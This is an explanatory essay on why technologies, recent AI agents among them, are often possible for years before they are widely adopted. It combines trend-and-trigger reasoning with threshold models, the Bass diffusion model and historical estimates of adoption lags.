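# Trends and triggers: why some AI capabilities exist for years before they are widely used

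## What does it mean to explain timing by a trend and a trigger?

Many technologies work for years before many people use them. AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one, are a recent example. In April 2023 the agent AutoGPT drew a burst of attention from programmers, but they soon found that it got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, and they stopped using it. In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published a personal agent, now named OpenClaw, that takes instructions over WhatsApp or Telegram and can manage a calendar, sort email and browse the web. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it became popular only in late January 2026, after a post on the forum Hacker News. The technical publisher O'Reilly writes that "none of the individual pieces are new". Scheduled jobs are decades old, and programmers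 had been building memory that lasts between sessions for years. According to O'Reilly, the big change since AutoGPT was that the underlying language models could now chain tools together and recover from errors.

The "trends and triggers" model explains the timing of a technology's adoption by a trend and a trigger together. Adoption here means regular use by people or organisations outside the group that built the technology. A trend is a gradual change, such as falling cost or rising quality, that makes the technology worth the trouble of using. A trigger is an event with a specific date that then sets off adoption. For OpenClaw, the trend would be the improvement in models and the trigger would be the Hacker News post. AutoGPT also got a burst of attention, but three years earlier, before models were good enough for it to last.

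The name "trends and triggers" is informal, and nobody writing about technology appears to have coined it. Its established use is in research on climate and war. Hendrix and Glaser (2007) studied civil conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa in *Trends and triggers*. A later article on conflict between states, *Trends and Triggers Redux* (2014), defines trends as long-term means, which may alter the baseline probability of conflict, and triggers as short-term deviations, which may alter it temporarily. These researchers have rainfall figures for peaceful years as well as violent ones. People who explain the timing of a technology have much weaker evidence, because they usually start from the take-off, when adoption begins to grow fast, and look back for an event just before it. In marketing, Reinhardt, Hietschold and Gurtner (2019) use a related but narrower idea in *Overcoming consumer resistance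 to innovations*, where they look for the "adoption triggers" that turn individual non-adopters into adopters.

### Three stages and three lags

Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into three phases, which Brian Arthur lists in *The structure of invention* (2007) as invention (the creation of new technologies), innovation (their commercial introduction), and diffusion (their spread). The division matters for timing because the phases respond to different pressures. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) cites earlier research which found that policies that raise demand worked well for spreading and refining existing technologies but less well for prompting radical inventions. So an event that sped up diffusion may not have sped up invention.

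Arthur's subject is invention, and his account explains why an invention so rarely has an exact date. To him, a technology is a means to a human purpose, and it works by exploiting some effect. Radio waves bounce off metal, which is an effect; the idea of using the echo to find aircraft is a principle. Inventing means linking a purpose with a principle, then making the link work by combining parts that already exist or can be made from existing ones. Each part may raise a problem, and the solution may raise another, until the remaining problems are ones people know how to solve.

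A long chain of problems had to be solved before Gary Starkweather's laser printer could work. The idea of painting an image onto a copier drum with a laser was already circulating. But to print a page in a few seconds, the beam had to switch on and off 50 million times a second, and the laser was too heavy to swing back and forth. Starkweather kept the laser still and swept the beam with a spinning many-sided mirror. The mirror's faces then had to line up to within six arc-seconds, which was too expensive to machine, so he designed a lens to correct the misalignment.

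Schumpeter's phases leave room for three lags, or periods between stages. One is the time between when people could have built something and when somebody did. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) discusses such cases, including randomised clinical trials. In these cases, "the capability already existed" means that the ingredients existed, which is hard to establish because one overlooked ingredient can make the claim false. For example, Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of invention at The Roots of Progress, described the first proto-bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. Nick Szabo then pointed out that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction.

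Another lag separates the first working version from a useful product. First versions tend to be poor. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a steamship that crossed the Atlantic more slowly than a fast sailing ship, and a transatlantic telegraph cable that took a whole day to transmit a few dozen words and failed permanently after three weeks. During this lag, "the capability already existed" means that someone had demonstrated it, so it matters exactly what they demonstrated. In 1995 a minivan drove from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for all but 50 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake, according to the university's page on the van, *Navlab 5*, so the capability demonstrated was steering. The builders said at the time that fully autonomous driving was ten to twenty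 years off.

The last lag runs from a useful product to common use, and here the phrase means that people could have used the product but mostly didn't. AI companies call this a "capability overhang", which OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that the models of September 2026 were already enough to transform large sections of the economy. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that people talk of a gap to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market fit. If Evans is right, the product is not yet useful to many of its supposed users, and the wait belongs to the previous lag.

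Penicillin shows how unclear these borders are. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that something in a mould stopped bacteria from growing (John Tyndall had noticed it in 1876). Usable penicillin arrived 13 years after Fleming's observation, once a team of biochemists at Oxford had isolated, purified and stabilised the active substance. Those 13 years come after the invention if the observation counts as the invention, but before it for Arthur, who counts an invention as complete only once a working version is ready for commercial development. OpenClaw's wait could likewise be decades, nearly three years or two months, depending on whether one counts from the oldest of its parts, from AutoGPT or from Steinberger's release.

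### Kinds of trigger

The events that people name as triggers are a mixed lot, but most are of one of these kinds:

- An outside shock. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and many physicists knew the idea by the late 1930s, but in Arthur's telling it stayed a scientific vision until the pressures of war.
- A product launch. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, spread at a speed that shocked the company itself.
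- A public demonstration. Within two months of his experiments with X-rays in 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen circulated an article with pictures of the bones in his wife's hand.
- A change in price, licence or access. A commentator's essay, *OpenClaw Deep Dive*, puts the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek down to access: many people in China could not easily use ChatGPT or Claude, and first met an AI that reasons and searches when DeepSeek offered one.
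- A new law. The HITECH Act of 2009 set aside billions of dollars to reward US hospitals for taking up electronic health records.
- The arrival of a missing complement, that is, of another product, skill or arrangement without which the technology is of little use. Navies could not read signal flags at a distance until ships carried telescopes.

These events affect adoption in different ways. A subsidy or a price cut lowers the cost of adoption, while a demonstration leaves the cost unchanged but changes what people know. The war fits the list only loosely, because it sped up an invention, the atomic bomb, that nobody adopted in the sense used here.

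Complements are hard to classify as triggers because they often arrive gradually. Ride-hailing needed smartphones, and several years passed between the first popular smartphones and the first successful apps, such as Uber and Lyft. There was no particular day on which enough people owned a smartphone, so it looks more like part of the trend. The same is true of new ways of working, a complement to AI that companies may now lack. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, argues that AI is still built for one person at a time, so a firm that gives it to 10,000 people has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. If firms learn to work differently, they will probably do so bit by bit, which would make the change hard to date.

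### Crawford's two gates

In 2022, Crawford published a similar model in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, an essay for The Roots of Progress. He argues that an invention must meet two conditions before it makes sense to ask why it took so long. First, it must be technically possible with the available science, components, materials and manufacturing methods. Aeroplanes were not possible before the internal combustion engine, nor skyscrapers before cheap steel girders. Second, it must have a market, which means someone can make it at a price that somebody will pay. Crawford's example of an invention that failed the second condition is the Korean movable-type press, which came before Gutenberg's but was not widely adopted.

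Crawford's standard is practical use. Early light bulbs burned out too quickly and early threshing machines broke down too often, so he treats them as interesting prototypes and does not count the wait from them. The wait begins once both conditions are met, and its length depends on how many people are doing research, how fast they hear of each other's work, how big the reward is and whether the invention is taboo. By this measure, a wait of some years is normal for a recent invention. Waits of decades were normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and waits of centuries were normal before that.

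Crawford's gates correspond to the trend, at least for the first two lags (he says little about diffusion), but his account has no equivalent of the trigger. He compares inventors to the molecules of a gas, whose individual paths are random although the gas as a whole behaves predictably at a given temperature and pressure. Once the gates are open, somebody will get through, but who does so and in which year is largely luck. Gwern's *Timing Technology* describes a similar picture, in which ideas lie fallow until the "ripe time" and progress depends on some people taking long shots that look unreasonable when they take them.

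A serious rival to the trigger explanation is that people try the same thing repeatedly while the trend creeps towards the threshold, the point at which adoption becomes worthwhile for a given user. Most tries fail, one comes late enough to work, and people later remember it as the event that started widespread use. AutoGPT and OpenClaw fit this explanation about as well as they fit the trigger explanation. Crawford's version is hard to disprove. He writes that he cannot immediately think of an invention gap it fails to explain, and a reader objected that an account which allows for social and cultural restrictions can explain any delay.

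### The claim that the event moved the date

It is close to a truism that conditions have to be right before a technology spreads, and a trend alone covers that. Someone who also names a trigger is claiming that adoption would have taken off appreciably later without the event. If it would have taken off the same month anyway, the event marks the date but doesn't explain it. Explaining timing by a trend also implies that the same event would have had little effect some years earlier. In the case of agents, AutoGPT is decent evidence for this. There is no comparable evidence that OpenClaw would have stayed obscure for long without one forum post.

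The HITECH Act offers such evidence because its payments went to some US hospitals and not to others. Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues compared the two groups from 2008 to 2015 in a *Health Affairs* study, reported by Healthcare Innovation. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. So growth increased by about 3 points a year even at hospitals the law did not pay, and it seems fair to attribute that much to the trend. The researchers attribute the remainder, 7.9 points a year in the study, to the law. Adler-Milstein, quoted in Medical Xpress (2017), expects people to look back on the law as the catalyst for US health care's shift to computers.

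A rough calculation suggests that the law brought near-universal use forward by five or six years. Adoption among nonfederal hospitals rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. If growth after the law had been 7.9 percentage points a year slower, hospitals would have reached the 2015 level in about 2021. This estimate assumes growth in a straight line, but adoption often speeds up by itself once it is under way. The ineligible hospitals were also a poor match in one respect. They had barely begun to adopt when the programme started, so they may have been further from speeding up than the eligible ones, regardless of the law. Both problems would make the law look more important than it was. Even so, this is far better evidence than most triggers have. The Hacker News post, for example, was open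 to everyone at once, so there is no group of ineligible programmers to compare with.

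## How can a slow trend and a sudden event together set a date?

A little arithmetic shows how a trend and a trigger can combine. Suppose that everyone who might use a technology would get the same net benefit from it, B, meaning what it is worth to them minus what it costs them in money and trouble. The trend raises B by the same amount, s, every year, so that in year t

B(t) = B0 + s·t

where B0 is the net benefit in year 0. People adopt when B reaches zero, which is their threshold. If B0 is −10 and s is 1, that happens in year 10, without any trigger.

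### Triggers that last

An event such as a price cut could also raise B permanently by 4. If it comes in year 7, B rises from −3 to 1 and everyone adopts at once, three years early. If it comes in year 3, B rises only from −7 to −3, and nobody adopts at that point.

The price cut in year 3 still has an effect, though. B keeps rising from −3 and reaches zero in year 6, four years earlier than it would have without the cut. So the cut seemed to fail, but it moves the date further than the event that seemed to work. Someone looking for the cause of the take-off would find no unusual event in year 6 and could easily overlook a price cut three years earlier.

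| Year of the event | Year adoption starts | Years gained | Years between event and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

An event worth 4 units can bring adoption forward by at most 4/s years, where s is the number of units the trend adds each year, because the trend would take that long to add 4 units by itself. The limit is four years if the trend adds one unit a year, eight years if it adds half a unit, and one year if it adds four. Price cuts and subsidies therefore matter most for technologies that are improving slowly.

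This limit holds only if people know about the technology. If most people have never heard of it, B can be well above zero while hardly anyone adopts it, and an event that spreads the news may bring adoption forward by many years. The Hacker News post about OpenClaw may have worked this way. But news can't produce lasting adoption while B is below zero, as AutoGPT's brief popularity suggests.

### Triggers that pass

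Suppose instead that the event raises B by 4 only from year 7 to year 8, as a shortage of a rival product might. Everyone adopts in year 7. When the shortage ends, the trend alone puts B at −2, so people will stop using the technology and return to it in year 10, unless using it has added at least 2 to its value.

Using a technology can add to its value in several ways. People learn how to get more out of it. They may already have bought equipment, which is a sunk cost, so only the running costs count against carrying on. Network effects may also make the technology worth more to each user as more people use it.

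If use adds too little value to keep people using the capability, the source of that value affects when they return. Suppose use has added only 1, so B drops to −1 in year 8 and people stop. If the gain was a skill they keep, they will return in year 9, a year earlier than without the event. If it was a network effect, it disappears as other users leave, and they will return in year 10, when they would have started anyway.

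Network effects can also delay adoption. If having everyone else join is worth 4 to each person, the technology is worthwhile from year 6, provided that everyone joins together. But the first person to join would get none of that benefit, so without a shock nobody joins until year 10. Even a brief shock in year 7 is enough to start adoption, because it gets everyone to join at the same time, and they then have no reason to leave.

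Whether adoption lasts depends on how far the trend has got by the time the shock ends, not on the size of the shock. A shock worth 8 in year 3 would bring everyone in, but when it ended a year later the trend would have reached only −6, and use would have to make up all 6 for adoption to last.

The best-known shock of this kind is the pandemic that pushed people into video calls and remote work, but it hit almost everyone at once, so an Indian case gives better evidence. On 8 November 2016 the government announced a "demonetisation" that voided about 86.4% of the currency in circulation by value, according to the *Online Appendix* to *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023). The study used data from a large provider of electronic wallets to compare places that the cash shortage hit harder with places that it hit less. The shortage was temporary, but the rise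 in wallet use that it caused persisted. Using a model fitted to the data, the study also estimated that adoption would have been 45% lower if one person's use had not made the wallet more valuable to others. This estimate is less secure than the comparison between places because it depends on the model being right. An earlier version of the paper (2018) also reported that the response depended substantially on the state of each area when the shock came, as expected from the arithmetic.

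The Napoleonic Wars gave parts of France a much longer shock. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) compares regions of the French Empire that the wars of 1803–1815 cut off from British trade to different degrees. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more, and the regions that gained spinning capacity this way still had more of it in the long run. Network effects seem less important for a spinning mill than for a payment system, so acquired skill and machines already paid for probably explain more of this persistence. These regions also had higher industrial output per head (measured as value added) into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. That would fit a trigger that brought forward a change other regions eventually made too.

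Use can also improve the technology for people who haven't adopted it yet. Paul David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, points out that makers often need feedback from users to find and fix the flaws in a new product. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called this "learning by using". Where this effect is strong, a trigger adds a fixed amount to B and also brings in users who make the trend steeper, so the limit of 4/s years no longer holds.

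### People who differ

So far everyone has had the same B, so everyone has adopted at the same moment. This is unrealistic, but it shows that adoption can jump from nobody to everybody in year 10 without a trigger.

David notes that firms pay different prices for labour, energy and loans, and produce on different scales. Some own old plant that still covers its running costs, so scrapping it would be a waste. Even if information about a new technology were free and instant, only some firms would have good reason to adopt it. The share with good reason grows as the technology improves, which David calls a "moving equilibrium".

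If these differences spread B0 evenly from −15 to −5 across the population, with s still at 1, people adopt at a steady rate between year 5 and year 15, and 20% have adopted by year 7. If a lasting event worth 4 then occurs, everyone who would have adopted over the next four years adopts immediately, and adoption jumps to 60%. After that it grows at the same pace as before.

People may also differ in how many others they want to see adopt first. The classic treatment is *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will, because the benefits then begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows, but he lists the spread of innovations among the model's uses.

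In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the first riot on "a crowd of radicals" and the second on one disturbed troublemaker among solid citizens.

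Let G(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by round t. Then r(t+1) = G[r(t)], and the spread stops when it reaches a share r for which G(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the curve is narrow, about six people or fewer end up joining. As the curve widens around the same average, the number rises slowly until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. A real crowd could pass that point because of a change so slight that, in Granovetter's words, "causal attribution would never be made".

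Chance can have the same effect. Granovetter supposes a city where each threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0, and a further 14% chance of containing exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So more than half of all crowds produce one rioter or none, although a crowd that matched the city's mix exactly would produce 100. If products spread this way, the same product could take off in one town and fail in another where people have the same tastes.

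Granovetter's model has no trend, but one is easy to add. Suppose the technology improves a little for the crowd that stopped at one person, so that everyone with a threshold above 0 needs to see one fewer user before joining. The two people who were waiting for two users now need only one, so they join, and everyone else follows. Adoption goes from 1 to 100 because of a slight, general improvement that nobody would put a date on. An event can have the same effect without the improvement. If someone gives a free copy to any one of the people holding out, there are two users, which is enough to bring in everyone else. But if everyone except the first person had needed to see at least five users, the same gift would have produced only two users. Before the gift, both crowds have one user, so an observer who can't see the thresholds can't tell them apart.

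Small differences between groups probably matter less in reality than in this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such differences, and so more predictable. This could be because, if people occasionally join a little before their threshold, someone will eventually fill a gap like the one at 1.

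People may also adopt an innovation some time after they reach their threshold. Oh and Porter (2018), in *Complex contagions with timers*, added a delay for each person between reaching the threshold and acting on it. People might be unaware of the innovation, undecided, or lazy. Uneven delays can slow the spread down or speed it up. In a group of four where everyone knows everyone, one person starts and the other three follow within five steps if each has a delay of four. If their delays are two, four and six, the group needs seven steps because of its slowest member. In another small network, uneven delays with the same average cut the time from 15 steps to under 14, since adoption could take a different path through the network. With such delays, an event may cause a take-off much later, so a quiet period after the event doesn't rule it out as the cause.

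### Take-off without a trigger

The standard model of how new products spread has no trigger at all. It comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, whose *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested it on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. Bass assumed that people buy for two reasons: some would buy whatever others did, and some buy because others already have. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, then those who haven't yet bought do so at a yearly rate of

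p + q·F

where p is the "coefficient of innovation" and q the "coefficient of imitation". Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are close to the averages that researchers have found across many products. At launch, people buy at a rate of 3% a year. When half of them have bought, the rest buy at a rate of 22% a year. Sales grow as this rate rises, and then shrink as the product runs out of people who don't have it.

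Solving the equation from F = 0 at launch gives the whole course of adoption, as the textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* shows step by step:

F(t) = p(e^((p+q)t) − 1) / (p·e^((p+q)t) + q)

Sales peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p+q), which is about 6.2 years after launch with the values above. If p is only 0.003, so that a tenth as many people buy without prompting, the peak comes after about 12.6 years. In that case, 4% of buyers have bought after five years, 26% after ten and 71% after fifteen. No event causes the faster growth after year 5, since p and q stay constant. But in any real market, something will have happened around then, and people can easily mistake it for the cause.

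Some products may be slow starters. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the longer a consumer durable took to get from development to market, the lower its coefficient of innovation (p) and the later its sales peaked. A technology that was slow to reach the market will therefore tend to spread slowly too, and its eventual take-off will seem to need a special explanation more than it does.

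An event can still move the date in the Bass model, and early events move it most. With p still at 0.003, suppose a publicity stunt brings in an extra 1% of the market overnight. At launch, this saves the 2.2 years that the first 1% would otherwise have taken. When 10% have already bought, it saves only about three months. An event at launch is also the hardest to recognise as a trigger, because the visible take-off comes years later.

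A good fit to the Bass curve doesn't prove that people imitated each other either. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, describes a later version in which falling prices and rising advertising multiply the rate of adoption. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, the rate is multiplied by the same number every year and the curve keeps its shape. Fitting the original model then gives a higher p and a higher q, so the coefficients that are supposed to measure innovation and imitation also include the effect of the price trend. Differences between people can produce a similar curve. If their B0 values follow a bell curve, a steady trend makes adoption start slowly, speed up and level off, even if nobody influences anybody else.

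A sharp take-off can come from a trend that reaches many similar people at about the same time, from imitation, or from the closing of a gap in people's thresholds for adoption. A take-off by itself is therefore not evidence of a trigger.

The Bass model has its own weaknesses as a rival explanation. Lilien and colleagues warn that most of its data come from successful products, and that little is known about the sales patterns of failed ones. The model also counts only first purchases, so its curve can never fall, even when people give a technology up. *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the UK and Germany, where policy changes and public arguments over cost slowed the adoption of solar panels even after the tipping point. The paper's own study of off-grid Bedouin communities in southern Israel found that adoption was slowing or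 declining in a substantial share of them.

### Waiting for the next version

In all of these models, improvement only encourages adoption. Rosenberg argued in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that buyers' expectations of future improvements are an important and neglected influence on when they adopt. Buyers who expect a much better version soon may sensibly put off buying one that is already worth having, though the delay can look irrational to someone who assumes they expect no change.

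Suppose that in year 12 a machine is worth 2 more than it costs, that a buyer can afford only one, and that going without it for a year costs the buyer 0.5. A buyer who expects no further improvement will buy now, but one who expects the trend to continue will wait, because a gain of 3 next year, less the 0.5 lost by waiting, is better than a gain of 2 now. The same is true the next year, so although the machine passed the threshold in year 10, this buyer will keep waiting as long as each year's improvement is worth more than 0.5.

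David applies the argument to industry. Firms that buy new equipment lose money if something better soon makes it obsolete, so a policy that speeds up innovation among equipment makers can delay adoption by their customers. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modeled firms that expect their current best technology to improve, tested the model on data, and found evidence for Rosenberg's claim about buyers.

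Buyers may be waiting for each other as well as for the manufacturer. David writes that when several incompatible networks compete, potential subscribers hold back in the hope that others will bear the cost of making the systems compatible. His example is teletext and videotext, two early ways of sending text to a screen. An agreed standard could end this waiting, which makes it a plausible trigger even if the technology itself doesn't change.

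This matters more when a purchase is harder to undo. Someone who rents software by the month has little reason to wait for the next version, unless using it means retraining staff or reorganising their work. The buyer of the machine, however, waits until the expected improvement falls below 0.5 a year. In that case a slowdown in the trend triggers adoption, and someone looking for a breakthrough just before the take-off would miss the cause.

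## How long do technologies wait between being possible and being common?

Crawford argues in The Roots of Progress that a long wait needs explaining only if it is longer than usual. Anyone who credits a trigger with ending a wait should therefore know how long waits usually last. Published estimates range from a few years to more than a century, largely because researchers choose different start and end points.

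### From possible to invented

The wait before invention is the hardest to measure, because nobody records when something becomes possible. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used the language model Claude to judge whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. According to Marginal Revolution, most could not have. Engines light and powerful enough for an aeroplane appeared around 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew about 15 years later. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came far later than they could have, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, were also quite late.

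A language model's estimate of when an invention became possible summarizes what people have written about it. Histories tend to explain why something was invented when it was, so they dwell on whatever arrived shortly before. A model that learned from them may mistake a helpful ingredient for an essential one, which makes the wait look too short. Overlooking an essential ingredient, such as the ball bearings in early bicycles, makes the wait look too long. Long waits are therefore easiest to believe for simple devices like the stethoscope, which is little more than a tube and has few ingredients to overlook.

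Potter published the full prompt and output for each invention, so specialists can check each one. To learn whether the errors run mostly in one direction, historians would have to date a sample of the inventions without seeing the model's answers.

The list also contains only things that somebody has invented, a problem that better dating would not fix. If something became possible in 1990 and nobody has thought of it yet, it has already waited 36 years, but it can't appear on any list. Most of the useful technologies we have arrived soon after they became possible, which Marginal Revolution calls reassuring, but the list can't show how long the missing ones have waited. Their absence would also make waits seem to shrink over time, because a listed invention that became possible in 1700 could have waited three centuries, while one that became possible in 1990 can have waited 36 years at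 most.

### From research to a large industry

For computing, the best-known evidence is a chart called the "tire tracks" because of how it looks. The US National Research Council first published it in 1995 and has updated it several times. Each field has one track for university research and another for industry research. A dashed line begins when the first significant product goes on sale, and a green line begins when the industry's revenue passes a billion dollars a year. According to the Computing Research Association (2015), the council identified nine such industries in 1995 and 19 in 2003.

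*Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995), by a committee chaired by Fred Brooks and Ivan Sutherland, found that a dozen major innovations had taken 10 to 15 years to get from research to commercial application, and that it had seldom happened faster. Drawing on the 2003 chart, the designer Bill Buxton wrote in *Forward into the Past* (2004) that it took about 20 years in almost every case to get from the laboratory to a billion-dollar industry.

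These figures are compatible because the committee measures the time until a product appears, and Buxton measures the time until it has a large market. But the 20-year figure is Buxton's reading of the chart. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) gives 10 to 15 years from research to a new kind of product, and only "decades" from first concept to successful market. Its examples took longer than 20 years. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, and the first successful program that let a personal computer recognise continuous speech came out in 1997. Researchers developed the basic methods for shading three-dimensional images in the 1960s, and consumer products began to use them in the 1990s.

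Buxton (2008), in *The Long Nose of Innovation*, argues from these cases that most of the work behind an apparently sudden success happens at low intensity over a long period, before the public has heard of the idea. Buxton calls this period the long nose and now puts its typical length at 20 years, though 30 years, as with the mouse, is not at all unusual. If the typical length is 20 years, any technology that will matter in the next ten is usually at least ten years old already. This is of limited use for forecasting, because most ten-year-old research never becomes an industry. *Information Technology Innovation* (National Academies, 2020) concludes that the time from research to commercial impact varies widely, and that it is hard to predict which research will pay off quickly.

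The chart probably overstates the typical wait. The council drew it to show that federally funded research eventually yields benefits, and described its examples as illustrative. The chart would leave out a product that a company conceived and sold within three years without drawing on university research. Twenty years is therefore a fair figure for successful computing technologies that began in publicly funded research, but not for computing products in general.

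The starting point can matter even more. Buxton says liquid-crystal displays took about 116 years to reach the mass market, counting from 1888, when a botanist discovered liquid crystals. But the first prototype display dates from 1968, and watches with these displays went into production two years later. Disc brakes are a better example of a long wait, because the device itself existed at the start. A British inventor introduced them in 1901, Chrysler put them in American cars in the early 1950s, and they became standard only in the 1980s.

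### From invention to arrival in each country

Economists have measured a different wait, from the invention of a technology to its arrival in each country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships to the internet. For most countries, nobody knows when the first steamship or telephone came into use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the growth that followed. In simplified form, their equation is

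y(t) = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − T)

where y is the logarithm of how much of the technology the country uses in year t, after an adjustment for income, and T is the year of arrival. The last term adds b3/(t − T) to growth each year, so it adds ten times as much five years after arrival as it does fifty years after. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b2 and b3 from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the T that best fitted each other country. Heavy or light use affects b1, so the method doesn't mistake a country that uses little of a technology for one that started late.

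The estimated lag for steamships, counted from an American patent of 1788, is 25 years for the United States, 80 for Argentina, 113 for Japan and 171 for Nigeria. Across all countries and technologies, the average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%.

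These dates are rough. For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method put the arrival more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results. They had no similar rule for dates that were much too late, so the average lag is probably somewhat too long. Even so, later work with more technologies gave similar averages: 42 years in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies, and 41 years for the 31 technologies studied by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. Here are some of their results:

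| Technology | Counted from | Average lag in years | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 to 180 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

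The average lag combines the wait for a product good enough and cheap enough to sell with the time that product takes to spread between countries. Cars and electric cars have nearly the same average lag, but the ranges suggest different reasons. Cars reached some countries half a century before others. Electric cars reached almost all the countries in the sample within two or three years of each other, more than three decades after General Motors built a prototype. So the electric car's lag was mostly a wait for a sellable product, while much of the car's lag was the time an existing product took to spread.

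### From product to common use

A technology that has arrived in a country may still not be in common use there. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people forecast badly because they confuse several kinds of wait. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can come and go much faster. Once a well-engineered product exists, software typically takes another 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

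Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a predecessor of the Waymo robotaxi in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the cars there. The main software example is Linux, a free operating system from 1991 that Microsoft adopted in 2012. Microsoft's adoption date is a weak measure of when Linux became common, because Microsoft sold the rival system and had a strong reason to delay.

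Brooks gives examples but no statistics, so the time scales are best read as an experienced engineer's rules of thumb. Brooks plausibly argues that software spreads slowly because businesses have to change how they work, and many prefer to see how it goes for others first. But that reason doesn't apply to software that people can use without changing much else.

Household surveys measure this last wait more directly. *The Illusion of Acceleration*, a post on the blog Reaction Wheel, reports that in the United States radio took 12 years to go from 10% of households to 75%, television took 9, and the personal computer took 24.

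### Is adoption speeding up?

The computer's 24 years do not fit easily with the common belief that each new technology spreads faster than the last. A *Harvard Business Review* article, which Reaction Wheel quotes, supports that belief by comparing the landline, which took decades to reach half of households, with the mobile phone, which took five years or less. Reaction Wheel calls the comparison unfair because early landline subscribers had few people to call, whereas the first mobile phone users could call everyone with a landline.

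Reaction Wheel proposes instead that adoption speeds up within each wave of technology and slows down at the start of the next. Electric lighting spread slowly because people had to build power stations and choose between direct and alternating current. Later electrical goods could use the existing supply, so even a fairly useless one could spread fast. The electric knife reached a third of American households in about seven years. The blender took three times as long, but far more households own one today. On this view, the personal computer spread slowly because it came at the beginning of a wave.

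The international figures show that technologies have spread faster over time. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later reached countries an average of 4.3 years sooner after their invention. This held both before and after 1950, so the digital revolution can't have started it. In Fink and colleagues' table, the median technology has an average lag of 50 years if it was invented before 1950 and 14 years if it was invented later. Basic oxygen steelmaking, kidney transplants and heart surgery all took 13 or 14 years, so the change isn't confined to electronics. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that poorer countries have caught up three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones.

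Reaction Wheel and the economists can both be right, because one measures how long a technology takes to reach a country and the other measures how quickly it spreads within a country. The personal computer reached the average country within 14 years, much faster than the telephone, but it spread through American homes more slowly than television had.

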